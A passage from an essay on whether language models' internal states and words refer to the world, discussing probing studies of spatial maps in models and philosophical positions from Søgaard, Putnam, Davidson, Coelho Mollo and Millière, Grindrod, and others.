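Later results depend heavily on what researchers try to read from the model. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports an R² of 0.988 for the coordinates of intersections in Manhattan, compared with 0.534 for a network with random weights, but does not show that the model uses these coordinates. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026), which probes models tuned to locate places from descriptions, finds the most precise coordinates in the later layers. Spatial reasoning gives weaker results. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), the R² for the quantities a model needs to solve spatial puzzles peaked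 at about 0.4. Changing these activations changed the model's answers, but the activations faded quickly and differed between kinds of puzzle. *From Text to Space* (2025) found more overlap between tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, where some units active while the model navigated a grid were also active on unrelated spatial questions.

Accuracy alone does not make such a map a map of anything real. Gurnee and Tegmark cite a 2012 study by Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh, which found that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth, so a model trained on enough Tolkien might learn an accurate map of a fictional place.

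### Five positions on meaning

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes inferential from referential meaning. Inferential meaning consists of relations between expressions, such as "Fido is a dog" implying "Fido is an animal". Referential meaning consists of relations between expressions and things. A model with only inferential meaning could have coherence but not correspondence. Søgaard finds five positions in the literature.

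| Position | Inferential meaning | Referential meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | no | no |
| Inference only | yes | no |
| Structure | yes | yes, because the model's representations match the structure of the world |
| Communication | yes | yes, because its words come from people who use them to refer |
| Feedback | yes | only in chatbots, because people correct their answers |

Søgaard suspects that most defenders of the "syntax only" position would accept "inference only" if pressed, since models clearly draw inferences they have not memorised. Søgaard holds a sixth view, which combines structure and communication. In this view, colour words might get their reference mainly from structure, and names mainly from communication.

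### Why matching structure is not enough

On the structural view, the map in Llama-2 is about the Earth because positions in it match positions on the Earth. The classic objection is Hilary Putnam's permutation argument, from *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). Putnam showed that one can change what every word refers to without changing which sentences are true.

Oslo, Paris and Lisbon lie in that order from north to south. Suppose "Oslo" referred to Paris, "Paris" to Lisbon and "Lisbon" to Oslo. To compensate, "is north of" would stand for a new relation, which Paris has to Lisbon and Oslo, Lisbon has to Oslo, and no other pair has.

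| Sentence | Usual reading | New reading | Truth value on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo is north of Paris | Oslo, Paris | Paris, Lisbon | true |
| Oslo is north of Lisbon | Oslo, Lisbon | Paris, Oslo | true |
| Paris is north of Lisbon | Paris, Lisbon | Lisbon, Oslo | true |
| Lisbon is north of Paris | Lisbon, Paris | Oslo, Lisbon | false |

The method works for any rule π that reassigns the objects in the world one to one. If a name used to refer to x, it now refers to π(x), and if a relation used to hold between x and y, its replacement holds between π(x) and π(y). Every sentence keeps its truth value, including sentences with "not", "and" or "all". So even a complete list of the true sentences would not determine what any of their words refer to. A set of coordinates has the same problem, because one can match it to any equally large collection of things by choosing suitable relations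 among them.

Søgaard discusses an older version of this objection, which Max Newman raised in 1928, and replies that the match between a model and the world is not trivial. Distances between a model's vectors are fixed, and they have to match relations that people recognise, whereas Putnam's substitute for "is north of" is an arbitrary list of pairs. Søgaard also points out that programs have extracted bilingual dictionaries by aligning the word vectors of two languages without seeing any translations. This would not work if every way of matching the two sets of vectors were equally good.

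This is a good reply to arbitrary matches, but natural relations can share a structure too. Among Oslo, Paris and Lisbon, "is north of" holds in the same cases as "is colder than". A map of 39,585 places is far harder to match by accident, but it would also fit a distant planet with the same geography. We would not say that Llama-2 contains a map of that planet. The dictionary example also connects words only with other words. Søgaard calls this weak referential meaning, because it relates a model to another representation of the world and not to the world itself.

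Putnam's argument applies to people as much as to machines. Anyone who thinks people can refer to Oslo must think something besides structure connects the word "Oslo" to the city, and the usual candidate is causation. Putnam objected that "causes" is just another word we could reinterpret, but most of his critics answer that causation itself makes the connection, whatever anyone means by "causes".

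### Words with a history

If an ant crawling on a beach happens to trace the words "Nero played while Rome burned", it has not written about Nero. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, takes this example from Putnam and asks whether language models are in the same position as the ant.

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that text-only models are in a position similar to that of an octopus in a thought experiment. Two castaways on separate islands exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the signals, and eventually cuts the cable and answers the castaways itself. Bender and Koller argue that the signal for "coconut" means nothing to the octopus because it has never seen a coconut.

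But the octopus, unlike the ant, learned its signal from castaways who sent it because of coconuts. According to a theory that Saul Kripke made famous, a name can pass from speaker to speaker and keep its reference even if the later speakers know almost nothing about what it names. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this to language models. In a version of their example, Lucy, who had never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and tells her teacher so. Her only belief about Peano is false, because Gödel proved it, but she has still said something about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words can refer in the same way, since the text it learned from consists of "forms with particular histories of meaningful use".

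This explains why the map in Llama-2 would be a map of the Earth rather than of its duplicate, and why a map based on Tolkien's books would not be of any real place. It also allows for error, since the name "Jane Austen" still refers to her even in a forged record.

Søgaard objects that history alone is too permissive. A model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would have the same causal connection to its training text as a capable model, so it would qualify too. Grindrod argues that a model's words can be meaningful because they depend on an existing language, even if the model has no meaningful mental states. In Gareth Evans's theory of names, for instance, some people keep a name attached to its bearer by dealing with the bearer, while others only borrow the name. Grindrod thinks models can borrow names but cannot help to keep them attached. If Grindrod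 is right, "Lisbon is on the coast" would be about Lisbon when a model writes it, but the activations that a truth probe reads might not be about anything.

### What a state is for

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, deal with internal states directly. They set two conditions for a state to refer to something:

- **Information:** the state carries information about the thing, possibly through a long chain of causes.
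- **Function:** evolution, learning or training has selected the state because it carries that information.

A text-only model easily meets the information condition, since people who deal with the world wrote its corpus. Most people have never been near enriched uranium either, but they can think about it because others have told them about it.

The function condition is harder to meet, and it matters because it determines what counts as a mistake. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping it, so a heart that stops has failed. Similarly, cells in the visual system have the function of detecting edges, so a cell that fires when there is no edge has misrepresented the scene.

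Suppose a model is trained on text from before 1913, and a truth probe gives a high score to "The aether transmits light." The model has made a mistake about light if the internal state the probe reads has the function of marking what is true, but no mistake if its function is to mark what the texts support. The activations and the score are the same in both cases, so a probe alone can't show which function the state has. We have to look at why training produced the state.

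Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument concerns models trained further on people's judgments of their answers. When this training rewards factual accuracy, it selects internal states that help the model answer accurately, and accuracy depends on the world. The argument doesn't require the model to be right every time, just as a heart doesn't have to pump perfectly.

Grindrod finds it odd that such a minor stage of training could give a model meaning it had lacked, when most of its abilities come from predicting text. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and reference are separate, since simple animals have states that refer and a complicated system may have none. This answers Grindrod, but another difficulty is that the training rewards what a rater *judges* to be accurate. A rater who believes that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis will reward a model for repeating it. If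 raters check answers against an atlas, the reward depends on the atlas. The argument works best where someone finds the answer by direct observation.

They argue more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough. There are far more possible descriptions than situations, so a model with limited capacity does better by tracking the situations than by memorising the descriptions. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Its activations came to encode the positions of the pieces. When Neel Nanda and colleagues edited those activations to turn one of the opponent's pieces into the player's own, the model predicted moves that fitted the altered board.

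However, a list of Othello moves completely determines the board, so the list cannot be coherent and wrong about the board. Ordinary text can be wrong about the world, and Krestnikov's results with models trained on one false rule suggest that a shared error may be as easy to compress as the truth. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves limit the argument to certain domains. The location of well-known cities is plausibly one of them, because a model that tracks it can predict many kinds of text, from timetables to weather reports.

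Their theory makes reference depend on history. If a network's random starting weights happened to be identical to those of a fully trained model, its states would refer to nothing on their view, even though it would write exactly the same text. Some people find this absurd. Søgaard raises a similar objection to the feedback position. If a pretrained model is so good at dialogue that further training leaves its weights unchanged, the chatbot and the original are identical, yet only the chatbot would have reference. Copies of both might circulate online, and only some of them would have reference.

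The consequence is less strange than Søgaard suggests. Photographs of two identical twins may match in every detail, yet each is a picture of a different person. But anyone who accepts the consequence must also accept that researchers cannot discover what a model's states are about from its weights and activations alone. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that reference is the kind of grounding that matters, but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

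### Davidson: could most of a model's beliefs be false?

Donald Davidson answered the isolation objection differently in *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge* (1983). He argued that beliefs are by their nature mostly true, so a person with a coherent set of beliefs has reason to think most of them are right.

His argument starts from how someone would interpret a completely unknown language.

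1. The interpreter can observe which sentences a speaker accepts and what is happening when the speaker accepts them.
2. If the speaker regularly accepts a certain sentence when it rains, the interpreter takes the sentence to mean that it is raining.
3. In the simplest cases, then, what a belief is about is whatever regularly causes it.
4. So a speaker cannot be wrong most of the time in these cases, because an interpretation that made most of the speaker's beliefs false would be a bad interpretation.

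If Davidson's argument worked for language models, a model with beliefs could not be isolated from the world. One standard objection is that interpreters who share a speaker's mistakes will judge the speaker correct, so agreement between them does not guarantee truth. Davidson replied that an omniscient interpreter using the same method would also find the speaker mostly right. Richard Foley and Richard Fumerton answered in 1985 that what such an interpreter *would* find proves nothing about our actual beliefs unless the interpreter exists.

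Another objection involves a brain that has spent its whole life in a vat, with a computer supplying its experiences. On Davidson's method, the brain's beliefs are about the computer's states, because those states cause them. The beliefs are then mostly true, but only because they are not about trees and rain.

The brain in a vat is the most worrying comparison for a text-only model. Other text is what regularly causes such a model to accept "It is raining", so an interpreter who followed Davidson strictly might conclude that the model's states are about text. The states would then be mostly accurate, and a probe for them would detect what the corpus supports. Davidson can avoid this conclusion by counting earlier causes, such as the rain that led somebody to write about rain, but then he needs a reason to prefer the distant cause to the near one. Coelho Mollo and Millière's function condition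 is one way to supply that reason.

In a 1990 essay on Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, Davidson himself argued that a conversation by text cannot show whether a computer means anything, because it hides how the computer's words connect with objects and events.

Even if the argument succeeded, it would establish little about whether any particular claim is true. A person whose beliefs are mostly true can still be wrong about the aether, and so could a model.

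### Intentions and propositions

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words need a speaker's intentions to have meaning. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone around her thinks she means the cricket bat, but what she said still seems false. So her intention, not the most natural interpretation, determines what "bat" meant. If language models have no such intentions, nothing determines what their words mean.

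They think history cannot take the place of intention, because Kripke's own theory says a speaker must intend to use a name as others do in order to borrow its reference. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has learned the word from other people but isn't using it to refer to the emperor.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that such intentions can be implicit, but argue that models lack even implicit ones. One of their reasons is that a model encodes the letters "bat" as the same vector whether they refer to the animal or the sports equipment. This is true only of the vector that enters the network. As Grindrod explains, a transformer repeatedly replaces each word's vector with one that depends on the words around it, so the activations for "bat" after a paragraph about cricket can differ from those after a paragraph about caves.

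Hattiangadi and Schoubye's definition of an implicit belief also makes it easier for models to have such beliefs than they acknowledge. They define implicit beliefs about something as internal units that correspond to its parts and vary systematically with the properties of those parts. They deny that a model has any memories about Jackson Heights or New York University from which it could work out a route between them. But Gurnee and Tegmark's probe could read the locations of places in New York from Llama-2's internal states, although not very accurately. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that these states don't encode what the *words* mean, which is what their argument requires. Even so, the states might be about New York. The conclusion in their title concerns a model's outputs, and a system might have internal states about the world without being able to assert anything.

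In *Language Without Propositions* (2026), Mácha argues that language models represent tokens and the relations between them, but nothing that corresponds to a proposition. Since only whole propositions can be true or false, the models would have no way to represent truth. Mácha calls this the truth representation problem and separates it from the truth source problem, which is that training text does not reliably mark what is true. Solving one would not solve the other, so a model trained only on truths might still be unable to represent them as true.

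On this view, a text-only model does not have coherence in the philosophers' sense, because coherence is a relation between propositions and the model has none. Connecting each word to its referent would not help, since a model could still combine "Paris", "is in" and "Spain" into a falsehood even if every part referred correctly. Mácha also cites an experiment in which correcting a model's answer about the capital of Namibia also made the model less likely to name Moscow as the capital of Russia. If the model stored propositions separately, correcting one should not damage another.

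Mácha's definition of a proposition requires units that can be changed independently, and the Namibia result is good evidence that models do not store facts as separate entries. But a state can belong to a whole sentence without being a separate entry. In Marks and Tegmark's experiment with Chicago and Toronto, the activations at the word "Canada" depended on which city came before it, so they represented more than "Canada" alone. The point about false combinations can also support the other side. "Paris is in Spain" is false only because "Paris" and "Spain" refer to something, so if a model makes factual mistakes, at least its words must refer to things.

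*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that training on text does not permit a model to track truth, because the training objective makes no reference to truth. But the objective makes no reference to latitude either, and Llama-2 acquired internal states that vary with latitude. Sceptics can fairly say that the model got its map from agreement among texts, and might have got a map of Middle-earth in the same way. But texts about Lisbon owe their structure to Lisbon, and people also learn most of their geography from such second-hand sources. Sceptics still need to show that a state shaped by those texts is only about the texts.

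### Checked answers, tools and images

Leading models no longer learn from text alone. The additions to their training help with two different problems: whether a model's states refer to the world at all, and whether those states are correct where the training text is wrong.

Training on problems with checkable answers helps with both, within limits. When a model is rewarded only if its code works when run, the reward does not depend on what most programmers believe. By Coelho Mollo and Millière's standard, this should select internal states because they track how the code behaves. For questions about history, though, the answer key usually comes from reference works, so the check compares the model's answer with more text.

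Tools differ in the same way. A search engine returns what other people have written, and Slocum and colleagues found that a false search result could mislead an unaltered model. A thermometer or camera gives a reading that no writer chose. But access to these tools does not change what the model's existing states are for unless the model also learns from the results.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that even a model like CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, is a poor candidate for reference, because its training rewards only correct matches, not success in the world. Pictures can still improve a model's evidence, because a photographer's mistaken beliefs about geography might affect the caption of a coastline photograph but do not change the coastline it shows.

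For the same reason, Coelho Mollo and Millière think attaching a robot body to a finished language model adds nothing to what the model's states refer to. In SayCan, a 2022 system, a language model broke instructions into steps and a separate controller moved the robot, but the language model never learned from the robot's successes or failures. In a later post about their paper, they point to newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training connects images, language and movement. Training preserves at least some of the states in these systems because those states help the robot act successfully. If such a robot reaches for a cup that is not there, it fails, even if every text it has processed implies that the cup is on the table.
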